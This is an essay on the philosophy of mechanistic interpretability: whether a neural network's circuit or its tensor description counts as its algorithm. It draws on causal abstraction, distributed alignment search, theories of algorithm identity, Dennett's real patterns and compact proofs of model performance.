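L is the low-level model, the network, and H is the high-level model, the algorithm. L_i is the network with an intervention i in place. Run gives the values of all the variables after the computation finishes. The function τ (tau) translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers. For example, when we patched the second pair's units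 in the hand-built network, the matching intervention on the algorithm set B2 to 0.

The translations don't have to cover everything in the network. The equation can hold exactly even though the three tests don't predict what changing the unit k1 would do. But every setting of the algorithm's variables, and every permitted intervention on them, must correspond to something in the network. This prevents researchers from adding steps that match nothing in the network.

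The simplest way to build the two translations is to give each variable in the algorithm its own group of network variables. The groups cannot overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. For each group, a rule turns its activations into a value of the corresponding algorithm variable. If the equation holds for interventions that set whole groups, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The three tests are a constructive abstraction of the hand-built network, with one pair of hidden units for B1 and another for B2.

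### Redrawing the variables

Separate groups may not exist in a trained network, because the same units often carry several pieces of information. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation before the grouping. A translation describes the network in new variables, and each setting of the old variables must correspond to exactly one setting of the new ones, so that no information is lost. Similarly, a surveyor can locate a point by its distances north and east of a landmark or by its distances along two diagonal roads.

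Geiger and colleagues propose defining implementation as abstraction under translation. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if, once the network is translated into new variables, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. The definition is relative to a chosen class of permitted translations, which could be only linear functions, for example, or all functions.

The choice of which class of translations to allow can change the verdict. Geiger and colleagues describe a machine with two inner variables. D1 records whether the first pair of inputs matches, and D2 records the final answer, which the machine computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out, because the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. Replacing D2 with the result of that comparison is a translation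 that turns the machine into the three equality tests.

Under this translation, a simple intervention on the algorithm becomes complicated in the machine. To set B1 to 1, we have to hold D1 at 1 and give D2 a new mechanism that tests only the second pair. Many people would deny that such a machine tests the second pair at all. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it implements the three tests, and they attribute the doubts to intuitions about what makes a good explanation. They acknowledge that, under mild conditions, a network would implement any algorithm that solves the same task if there were no limits on translation.

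Geiger and colleagues treat implementation as a relation between two mathematical models, so matrix multiplication does not have to be physical to implement an algorithm. Even a claim about a brain has to begin with a mathematical description of the brain. However, they also list neural networks as examples of computational models, along with Turing machines and Python programs. The tensor description can therefore implement a shorter algorithm and still be a computation in its own right, so the claim that it is only an implementation needs further support.

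### Distributed alignment search

To use this definition on a trained network, researchers need a way to find the right translation. Suppose a network keeps track of two facts, p and q, each 0 or 1, using one unit that holds p − q and another that holds p + q. The units hold (−1, 1) on an input where p is 0 and q is 1, and (1, 1) on an input where p is 1 and q is 0. Patching p from the second input into the first without changing q should give (0, 2), the units' values when both facts are 1. But copying the first unit gives (1, 1), which changes q as well, and copying the second unit changes nothing.

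The problem disappears if we treat the two activations as a point on graph paper and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The point's new coordinates are p and q, each multiplied by √2. The first input is at (0, √2) and the second at (√2, 0). Copying the second input's first coordinate into the first input gives (√2, √2), and rotating the axes back gives (0, 2), as required.

Researchers use distributed alignment search to look for a rotation like this in layers with many more units. They propose an algorithm and choose a layer where the network might encode one of the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, rotate the activations in that layer, and copy some of the rotated coordinates from one run into the other. Then they rotate the activations back and let the forward pass finish. In the algorithm, they set the variable to the value it takes on the other input, and they compare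 the algorithm's output with the network's.

With an arbitrary rotation, the network's outputs will often disagree with the algorithm's predictions. The search adjusts the rotation in small steps to make them agree more often, much as training adjusts weights. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the search succeeds, it finds a linear subspace, a set of directions in activation space, that can play the role of the algorithm's variable. Researchers measure success by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patching tests in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use this accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network when the match is not exact.

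### A network that learned the equality task

Some researchers had argued that comparing pairs of objects requires a symbolic architecture, and that neural networks could not generalize correctly. But Geiger and colleagues report that networks trained by standard methods did generalize, as long as each object was represented by a pattern of several numbers, called a distributed representation. This raised the question of whether training had produced the three equality tests.

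In an earlier study, Geiger and other researchers looked for the three tests inside the trained network. They found no grouping of units that matched the algorithm's variables, so the network lacked the tidy layout of the hand-built one. They did find a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which made the tests an abstraction of the network under a linear translation.

This result partly answers Rumelhart and McClelland's objection. Training produced weights that fit the three tests, although nobody wrote the tests into the network or compiled its weights from them. This is a favourable case, because the network performs a single task and psychologists had already proposed a simple algorithm for it. The result shows that training can produce an implementation of a short algorithm, but not how often this happens in a language model that has learned thousands of tasks.

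Rotating a layer's activations is a simple kind of translation. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix, and a suitably adjusted matrix would give the same results from the rotated ones. That step therefore gives no reason to treat the individual units as the network's real variables. Olah suggests that the units might still matter because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This often encourages networks to align a feature with a single unit, much as processors that work on bytes encourage programs to store one item per byte. He adds that many neurons are still hard to interpret this way.

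A rotation can also miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks encoded each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size. If the same symbol appeared twice, the vectors for both occurrences lay along the same line, so no rotation could separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes in this way.

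The opposite risk is that the search finds a false match. Because it adjusts the rotation to fit the proposed algorithm, it may pick out directions that behave correctly only on the kinds of input used in the search. Geiger and colleagues warn that more powerful search methods increase this risk. A convincing match should therefore also hold on other kinds of input.

### Mistakes inside a network

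Another argument for the view comes from the possibility of error. Suppose a trained network fits the three equality tests almost perfectly, but one pair of different objects puts its hidden units into the state they normally have for matching objects, so the network gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to explain the error by saying that the network misrepresented the two objects as the same. That explanation treats the three tests as the network's algorithm and the error as a failure to carry it out. The tensor description contains no such failure, because the network did all its arithmetic correctly.

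One difficulty with this argument is that a longer algorithm could include the exception, and the network strictly implements that one by Geiger and colleagues' definition. They suggest that the shorter algorithm might still explain more, because simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better and a larger system that contains the network may correct the odd answer as an error.

We can also call the answer wrong without knowing the algorithm, because the task, which Marr's computational level describes, determines which answers are correct. We need the shorter algorithm only to locate the error inside the network. To say that the network went wrong in comparing the second pair, rather than in combining the two results, we have to assume that it compares the second pair at all.

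## The view that both descriptions are algorithms

Someone can agree that the hand-built network implements the three equality tests and still call its matrix multiplications an algorithm. On this view, "algorithm" and "implementation" are relative terms, like "parent" and "child". A procedure can be an algorithm relative to the more detailed procedures that carry it out, and an implementation relative to the less detailed procedure it carries out.

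### Levels within levels

Geiger and colleagues give an example from the training of neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on a few examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It doesn't specify how far each weight should move. Adam, a popular version, sets the distance separately for each weight, using running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. Adam is therefore one way of implementing gradient descent. It is also an algorithm that many different programs implement, because each program has to settle further details, such as the learning rate, a number that scales all the moves.

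The levels are more loosely related here than in the hand-built network. Two programs that both count as gradient descent usually produce different weights from the same examples, whereas a network that implements the three equality tests must give the same answers as the tests.

The hand-built network also has a level between the matrices and the tests, namely the formula that gives y in terms of the gaps within the two pairs. The matrices implement the formula, and the formula implements the tests. Unlike the tests, the formula gives the network's output for inputs such as (0,1,0,200).

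*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proves that such levels can form a chain. If one description abstracts a circuit, and a shorter description abstracts that one, then the shorter description also abstracts the circuit. But the errors can add up. If each description's output is within 0.01 of the output one level down, the top description's output may differ from the circuit's by almost 0.02.

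Some frameworks for interpretability add levels to Marr's three. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses four and illustrates them with a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At the computational level, the task is to supply the missing attribute for a given subject and relation. A possible algorithm raises the scores of attributes associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then combines the scores and picks the highest. The next level down contains primitives, the basic operations that make up the algorithm. Vilas and colleagues suggest a key-value memory, which detects a pattern such as "France" and adds information associated with it. At the implementation level, particular layers of the network implement this memory.

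Vilas and colleagues warn against confusing a model's primitives, the basic operations of its algorithm, with the neurons and activation functions that designers programmed. Primitives can emerge during training, so on this account they need not be the operations of the model's functional architecture in Pylyshyn's sense. Vilas and colleagues also point out that descriptions of the implementation can be more or less abstract, depending on whether they refer to neurons, circuits or whole modules. To describe an algorithm, a description therefore has to give the steps that produce the result, not just leave out detail.

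### When are two algorithms the same?

Anyone who says that a network runs two algorithms needs a way to count algorithms, because the matrices and the equality tests might be one algorithm in two notations. The same problem arises when researchers give rival accounts of how a small network does modular addition, or claim that two separately trained models add by the same method.

In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, the mathematician Noson Yanofsky describes two extreme views of when programs share an algorithm. One is that every program is its own algorithm. By that standard, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it would give a network a new algorithm. The other is that all programs that compute the same function share an algorithm, so all correct sorting programs share one. Yanofsky takes a position in between, treating an algorithm as a class of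 programs that are essentially the same, but he writes that whether two programs belong in the same class is "really a subjective decision".

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no single precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 12 and 42, one version divides 42 by 12 and gets a remainder of 6, which divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. The other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 42 becomes 30, 18 and then 6, and 12 then becomes 6. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, but the subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned division can use it.

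The difference between the two versions can disappear at a lower level. Suppose we program both on a Turing machine that writes each number as a row of marks. The natural way to divide on such a machine is by repeated subtraction, so both versions become the same program, and nobody could tell from it which version the programmer had in mind. For this reason, Blass and colleagues prefer a notation called the abstract state machine, in which a step can be as large as the programmer likes. Division can then be one step in one program and several subtractions in another.

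They also argue that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program produces a long text and another processes it. We can store the whole text, which takes more memory, or produce each character again whenever the second program needs it, which takes more time. A programmer who is short of memory or time will call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both may treat the choice as an implementation detail.

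Even one person with one purpose can struggle to say when small changes produce a new algorithm. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, moving smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeating this on each side. Some versions choose the median of three items. Using the median of five instead hardly seems to create a new algorithm, and neither does using seven. But if we keep enlarging the sample until it is the whole list, finding the first median is almost as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the method quicksort. Training also changes a network's weights in small steps, so there may be no exact moment at which the network switches from one algorithm to another.

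The logician Yiannis Moschovakis is more hopeful about a definition. His *What Is an Algorithm?* (2000) defines algorithms using recursive equations, which describe a procedure partly in terms of itself. Mergesort, for example, sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half by the same method and merging the results. One machine may sort the left half first, another the right half, and a third both at once. All three implement mergesort, and Moschovakis sees no good reason to choose one of them as mergesort itself. He therefore identifies the algorithm with what the equations define. He also counts the machines as algorithms of a special kind, which supports the view that both descriptions of a network are algorithms.

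By Moschovakis's criterion, two recursive definitions give the same algorithm if we can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and relabeling the values one for one. If we write a network as one equation per unit, the network with the doubled and halved weights gives the same algorithm as the original, because each value of the altered unit is replaced by its double. The hand-built network and the three equality tests are different algorithms by this criterion, because the network takes nine equations and the tests take three.

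The test is too strict for many comparisons between models, because two separately trained networks will almost never match unit for unit. Moschovakis does not claim that his approach is the only one, or even an adequate one, and he acknowledges in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* that the field has no generally accepted definition of an algorithm. Gurevich's *Algorithms vs. Machines* disputes Moschovakis's claim that no state machine describes mergesort at its natural level, and presents an abstract state machine that does.

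### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use "interpretation" rather than "algorithm" because an interpretation belongs to a chosen level, which is set by its variables. If any level were allowed, two networks that give the same outputs on a task would always share an interpretation, because a model that goes from input to output in a single step is an abstraction of both.

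Sun and Toneva also designed a test, called congruity, that does not require knowing the algorithm. They make variants of two networks, A and B, by changing parts that do not affect performance on the task. They then check whether A's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to B's, and do the same for B. Activations are close if a linear function can convert one set into the other with little error. If the networks share an interpretation, neither should be consistently closer to its own variant than to the other network. The score is 1 when the networks are closer to their own variants half the time, and 0 when they always are.

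They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to tell whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods, four that sorted the list and two that looked for repeats, and made 100 networks of varying sizes for each. Networks with the same method had high congruity. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between those and the other two. The test can therefore show degrees of similarity, which suits the flexible notion Blass and colleagues describe.

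Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The scores fit earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But the models in each family share a design and training data, which may account for some of their similarity.

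Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A comparison of GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech scored 0.48, although few people would say that it uses the same algorithm for both. Sun and Toneva also acknowledge that the level at which the test compares networks depends entirely on which changes researchers use to make the variants.

### Which level fixes what the model computes?

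The tensor description fixes what the model computes, apart from rounding, if "fix" means determining every output. The equality tests give the hand-built network's answers only for inputs of 0 and 1, and never give the number 0.01.

"Fix" can also mean settling which function the outputs count as computing, which requires an account of the task. On inputs of 0 and 1, the hand-built network answers "same relation" exactly when the input contains an even number of 1s. The same matrices could therefore compare pairs of shapes or check whether a count is even, as some computers do to detect errors in transmitted data. The network's task depends on what the inputs stand for and how people use the answer. Correct answers alone may not reveal the task. Vilas and colleagues point out that a model that appears to recognize animals may rely on other cues that happened to accompany animals in its training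 images.

Finally, "fix" can mean determining which differences matter, and a circuit can do this. Changing the first pair of inputs from (0,1) to (1,0) activates a different hidden unit but never changes the hand-built network's answer. Changing the pair from (0,1) to (1,1) always changes the answer if all inputs are 0s and 1s. The equality tests explain both facts, because the answer depends only on whether the two inputs in each pair are equal. The tensor description gives the result of each change, but we have to work out the pattern ourselves.

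### Is the higher level redundant?

The tensor description determines whether a higher-level description fits. Once we have chosen the inputs and decided which units correspond to which equality test, we can calculate from the matrices whether the tests hold, so two networks with identical tensor descriptions cannot differ on this. The tests do not fully determine the matrices, however. For example, the last matrix could contain either −0.99 or −0.5, and the network would still give the right answers.

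However, the lower-level description may fit several higher-level ones, as the Turing machine program fits both versions of Euclid's method. The network's function also depends partly on how people use it, which is not recorded in the weights.

A critic can object that if every fact about the circuit follows from the tensor description and a choice of translation, the circuit is only a shorter restatement. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) maintain that each of Marr's levels contributes something the others don't. They argue that nobody could discover a flocking rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbours" by studying a single bird. This is a good argument against studying neurons one at a time, but the tensor description covers all the units and their connections. It is more like a complete record of the flock, from which someone could in principle work out the rule.

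Mergesort provides a better answer to the critic. Moschovakis shows that sorting eight items this way takes at most 8 × 3 = 24 comparisons. The proof uses only the recursive equations, so it applies to every machine that implements them, whichever half it sorts first, while a proof from one machine's instructions would cover only that machine. Similarly, an account of carrying could explain why two models with different weights make the same mistakes, whereas each model's tensor description covers only that model. The circuit description can capture what several networks have in common, though it adds no new fact about a single network's outputs.

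The activations and the result of an equality test can both cause the output, though the critic might reply that the activations leave nothing for the result to cause. The two are not rivals because, in the hand-built network, changing the result of the second test from "yes" to "no" just means giving its two hidden units unequal values. The higher-level description specifies which changes to those units affect the answer.

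### Does relativity empty the question?

If descriptions at every level count as algorithms, asking for "the" algorithm may seem pointless. Sun and Toneva note that any circuit is an interpretation of itself and that, at the other extreme, the computation can always be described as a single step from input to output. Someone could then describe the algorithm correctly without having learned anything about the network.

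Geiger and colleagues reply that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just why it gave a fixed list of answers at one time. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this with the three equality tests, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or applied only to a narrower range of objects. A description that maps input to output in one step, and covers only shapes and faces, gives us no reason to expect her to succeed or to fail.

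For such predictions to work, the system has to represent a match between arrows the same way it represents a match between faces. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely when the translation between system and algorithm has little to do with how the system works. Some translations are therefore more useful than others, even if all satisfy the definition of implementation.

According to this reply, the best description depends on what someone wants to explain. Once that is settled, the answer is a matter of fact, because the child either succeeds with arrows or does not. The reply is most convincing when the higher-level description is exact for a stated range of inputs, as the equality tests are. If a circuit only roughly matches its network, researchers must also decide how much error an implementation may contain before they can call the circuit one of the network's algorithms.

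## The view that circuits are idealizations or real patterns

Physicists often treat a gas as points that take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the resulting law predicts the pressure of many real gases well. A circuit may be a similar description of a network. It would then be false in detail, and so not the network's exact algorithm, but it would be more than a convenient summary because it would still capture something in the network.

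### Idealization and approximation

The philosopher John Norton, in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), distinguishes approximations from idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the thing itself, such as the pressure of a gas rounded to the nearest unit. An idealization, such as a gas made of point particles, is a different system, often an imaginary one, that resembles the real one in some respects.

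Rounding a network's weights gives an approximation of the network. Even slight rounding can do a lot of damage. If we round −0.99 to −1 in the hand-built network for comparing pairs, its output becomes

y = ReLU( |p − q| − (p + q) ).

When one pair matches and the other does not, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 0.01, so the network now outputs "same relation" for every input of 0s and 1s. The three equality tests don't resemble the weights, but they give the right answer for all sixteen of these inputs. Closely matching the network's numbers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving its behaviour.

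Researchers idealize when they treat everything outside a circuit as if it had no effect on the task, although they know it has some. Leaving something out is not enough to count as idealization. For example, the equality tests omit the network's second hidden layer without implying that it does nothing.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealizations by their purpose. Scientists use Galilean idealization to make a problem manageable, and expect to remove the false assumptions later. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the causes that matter most to the result. In multiple-models idealization, they use several incompatible models of one thing because no single model serves all their purposes. If a researcher plans to add a circuit's missing parts once better tools exist, the idealization is Galilean. If the researcher thinks those parts make no important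 difference to how the model does the task, it is minimalist, and there is no reason to add them. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that many idealizations are permanent parts of science because they help limited human minds grasp causal patterns in a complicated world.

### Dennett's noisy bar codes

If a good description can be false, we need some other way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test based on the length of descriptions. He was asking whether beliefs are real, but he began with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced five black bars. It also changed some dots at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the noisiest, where no trace of the bars remains.

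We can always transmit such a picture as a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits, one per dot. Or we can state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. With 1% noise there are nine exceptions, and locating each one takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

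How much noise a pattern can have and still count as real depends on how efficiently we encode the exceptions. With 25% noise, a list of their positions would take over 2,200 bits, far more than the bit map. But exceptions are rarer than regular dots, and the best code that uses this fact needs only about 730 bits. The bars are therefore still a real pattern, though a simple list of exceptions would not show it.

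A simple pattern is often useful enough despite its exceptions. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. Brown may claim that his pattern is more real, but Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich because his method lets him make more bets. Dennett sees the same tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy in science, for example when engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. Similarly, a researcher may prefer a circuit with a few parts to one with hundreds that matches the network more closely.

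Dennett's other main example is closer to a neural network because its lowest level is completely known. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes step by step according to one rule: a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours is on at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. But some groups of five "on" cells, called gliders, re-form a little further along every four steps, and predicting where a glider will go is much quicker than working out each cell. The prediction fails if stray "on" cells get in the glider's way. Dennett still thinks that gliders are real patterns, and that people who ignore them do a lot of unnecessary calculation.

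### A table of sums

Addition modulo 113, a common task in research on small networks, shows how lenient the test is. We add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A full table of answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers, which takes about 6.82 bits to specify, so the table takes about 87,000 bits.

Suppose a network gets some of these sums wrong. We can describe its answers by stating the rule, which is very short, and listing the exceptions. Each exception takes about 13.64 bits for its place in the table and 6.82 for the network's answer, or about 20.5 bits. If the network makes 1,000 mistakes, the list takes 20,500 bits, less than a quarter of the length of the table. Since an exception takes three times as many bits as an ordinary table entry, the rule and list together stay shorter than the table until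 roughly a third of the answers are wrong.

A better code makes the test even easier to pass. We can mark every entry as right or wrong, which takes 12,769 bits, and then list only the wrong answers, at 6.82 bits each. This is shorter than the table until about 85% of the answers are wrong. By Dennett's test, modular addition would be a real pattern in the answers of a network that got five sums out of six wrong. That result is defensible, because a network that guessed at random would be right less than 1% of the time. But few people would say that such a network adds by this rule, so a claim about its algorithm needs better evidence than that the rule shortens the description.

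The table also records only the network's answers. A network that stored all 12,769 sums separately could produce the same table as one that calculated them, and the same rule would compress the table in either case. Dennett makes this point with a second set of pictures. He scattered black dots most densely around five vertical lines, then repeatedly replaced the dots in a small window with the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although the program never printed ten black dots and then ten white ones. Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to describe both sets of pictures as bar codes and ignore how they were made.

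That attitude suits someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Dennett describes Jerry Fodor as holding a stricter view, that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also appears, with less noise, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Circuits should meet this standard, whether or not beliefs should, because a circuit is a claim about what happens inside a network.

### Compressing the inside of a network

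The hand-built network shows what the stronger claim requires. A rival to the three equality tests compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. It gives the right answer for all sixteen input combinations, because both methods output "same relation" exactly when the number of 1s is even. The two descriptions are equally short and compress the table of answers equally well.

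Patching distinguishes the original method from its rival. Both of the rival's comparisons give "no" on the input (0,0,1,1) and "yes" on (0,0,0,0). If the network used the rival method, replacing one "no" with a "yes" from the other input should change the answer to "different relations". But all the hidden units are 0 on both inputs, so copying any of them from one run to the other changes nothing. The original three equality tests correctly predict the answer in all 512 experiments of this kind, which cover 16 × 16 ways to choose the input and the source of the new values, for each of two pairs of units to patch.

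A claim about the algorithm therefore has to compress the results of interventions as well as the network's ordinary answers. The translation between the network and the algorithm should also count towards the length of the description, because a long enough translation can contain most of the computation. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse defends a similar principle in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, he holds that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex an interpretation people need to find it. The translation for the equality tests is short, since it only involves checking whether two units are equal.

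Millhouse also questions Dennett's claim that a high-level model is a compressed record of a system's detailed behaviour. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), he accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern, but argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's view of models. The gas laws give one possible reason to doubt that view. Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up* that these laws describe a gas with three quantities although it has around 10²³ degrees of freedom, and that nobody can recover the molecules' positions from them. He still calls them real patterns, but lossy ones, which allow only an approximate or statistical reconstruction. Most circuits are lossy too. Someone who knows that a model copies a name from earlier in the sentence cannot work out its thousands of activations from that alone.

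### Errors and near misses

Geiger and colleagues give another reason to accept a description that does not fit perfectly. In their example of the network that misjudges one pair of objects, the longer algorithm that includes the exception fits better than the three equality tests. But we can say that the network made an internal mistake only if we prefer the three equality tests as the description.

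The argument matters because interpretability researchers often say that activations represent things. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for representation: the activations must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information in the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the thing. If we always chose the algorithm with the best fit, we would treat every apparent misrepresentation as another rule of the algorithm rather than an error. Anyone who thinks networks have representations therefore has a reason to prefer some simpler algorithms to more accurate ones.

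Someone who prefers the tensor description can avoid this conclusion by no longer talking about representation inside networks. The argument also leaves open which simple algorithm to choose, which depends partly on whether the exceptions share a pattern. Suppose a network for modular addition gets all 113 sums wrong when the first number is 7, because it treats 7 as 8. Listing these exceptions takes about 2,300 bits, whereas "treat a first 7 as 8" takes very few. That clause is then worth adding to the algorithm, as the extra detail in Brown's pattern was, and the longer algorithm locates the mistake more precisely than a simpler one like Jones's would. If the 113 wrong answers had nothing in common, adding them to the algorithm would only copy out the data.

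Geiger and colleagues also suggest why the simple algorithm might be more than a convenient description. A system that must learn a hard task from limited examples may succeed by finding the same regularities that let people describe the task briefly. They cite suggestive evidence that some networks first memorize answers and then gradually replace them with a general method.

M does not satisfy the equation for causal abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree after every permitted intervention. Approximate causal abstraction relaxes this by measuring how far apart they are:

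error = average over i of d( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ).

The function d gives the distance between the two sides of the original equation, which is 0 when they agree. If the interventions are patching tests and d is 1 whenever the final answers differ, the error is the share of tests that the algorithm gets wrong, and 1 minus the error is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers can also use the largest distance instead of the average, which is much stricter because one failure in 10,000 tests then produces the maximum error. The mathematics doesn't determine which measure to use or how much error to allow, and these choices can affect whether a circuit measured in a real model counts as faithful.

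### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures both the brevity and the error of an explanation of a network by the proof it makes possible. The proof must guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network on a task. A better explanation should permit a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

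"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers that find the largest number in a list. One can prove how accurate such a model is without understanding it, by running it on every list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, this takes 64⁴, or almost 17 million, runs. An explanation of how the model works makes a shorter proof possible. If the model attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most, one can check both facts in its weights and draw a conclusion about many lists at once.

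A proof that takes this shortcut cannot rely on the idealization that everything outside the explanation has no effect, because that is false. It has to limit how large the effect could be and assume the worst up to that limit, so the guaranteed accuracy is usually lower than the real accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to higher guaranteed accuracy.

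The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A hundred such errors that push the output in random directions mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a proof that bounds each one separately has to add up a hundred worst cases. The guarantee can then become useless even though the explanation is almost right, so a weak guarantee is not good evidence that an explanation is wrong.

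Researchers have since used compact proofs to choose between explanations. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed conflicting accounts of how such networks work, none of which yielded a useful guarantee of accuracy. The paper's new account yielded a proof that took 30% of the time needed to check every case, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to the nonlinear step in models that do modular addition. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, which has far more leftover effects.

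A good explanation needs more than brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but does not generally help anyone understand it. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), draws several other virtues from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, scope and agreement with what people already know. Another is being hard to vary, meaning that changing the details would spoil the explanation. A list of exceptions is easy to vary because one can always add another entry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many of these virtues, but say that researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity.

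### Is the pattern only in the observer?

Researchers choose the task, the inputs and how much error to accept, so a critic can object that a circuit reflects their interests more than it reflects the network. Dennett accepts that the patterns people notice depend on the observer. If someone translated the dots of a noisy bar code into a string of digits and letters, most readers would see no pattern. But a description shorter than the string would still exist, and Dennett thinks the pattern's success in prediction shows that it is not just a product of the observer. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, he remarks, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. The corresponding test for a circuit is whether it predicts how the network responds to new inputs and new interventions.

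This reply shows that a pattern can be real, but not that it is the only one. Dennett describes two people who agree on everything a machine will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines. Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett holds that the question of which machine it really is has no answer, and that the choice between such patterns is "up to the observer". If he is right, whether a network made an internal error may also depend on the choice of M. Interventions can rule out many rivals, as they did with the other way of comparing pairs, but they may not always leave exactly one.

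In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ladyman and Don Ross tried to make the standard less dependent on the observer. They require a real pattern to support predictions about unobserved cases. Its description must also have less logical depth than the bit map, roughly meaning that it takes less computation to unpack. Finally, no real pattern with less depth may support the same predictions. A circuit would fail this last condition if a simpler account supported the same predictions.

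McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, although several causes usually contribute to the data. His example is the height of the sea. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge at the equator, differences in gravity make it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides and winds add smaller variations. Each of these patterns is noise to someone who studies another. Similarly, other circuits in a language model may produce whatever one circuit leaves unexplained.

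McAllister also argues that compression cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. A cause can keep working the same way while other influences around it grow, until some unrelated pattern compresses the data better. In a network, a circuit might account for most of the output on one set of prompts and very little on another, while working the same way on both. McAllister concludes that every pattern in data corresponds to something in the world. But if every pattern is real, calling a circuit real is no reason to prefer it to any other description. Besides measuring compression, researchers who study networks can hold the other influences fixed and change only the part they are interested in.

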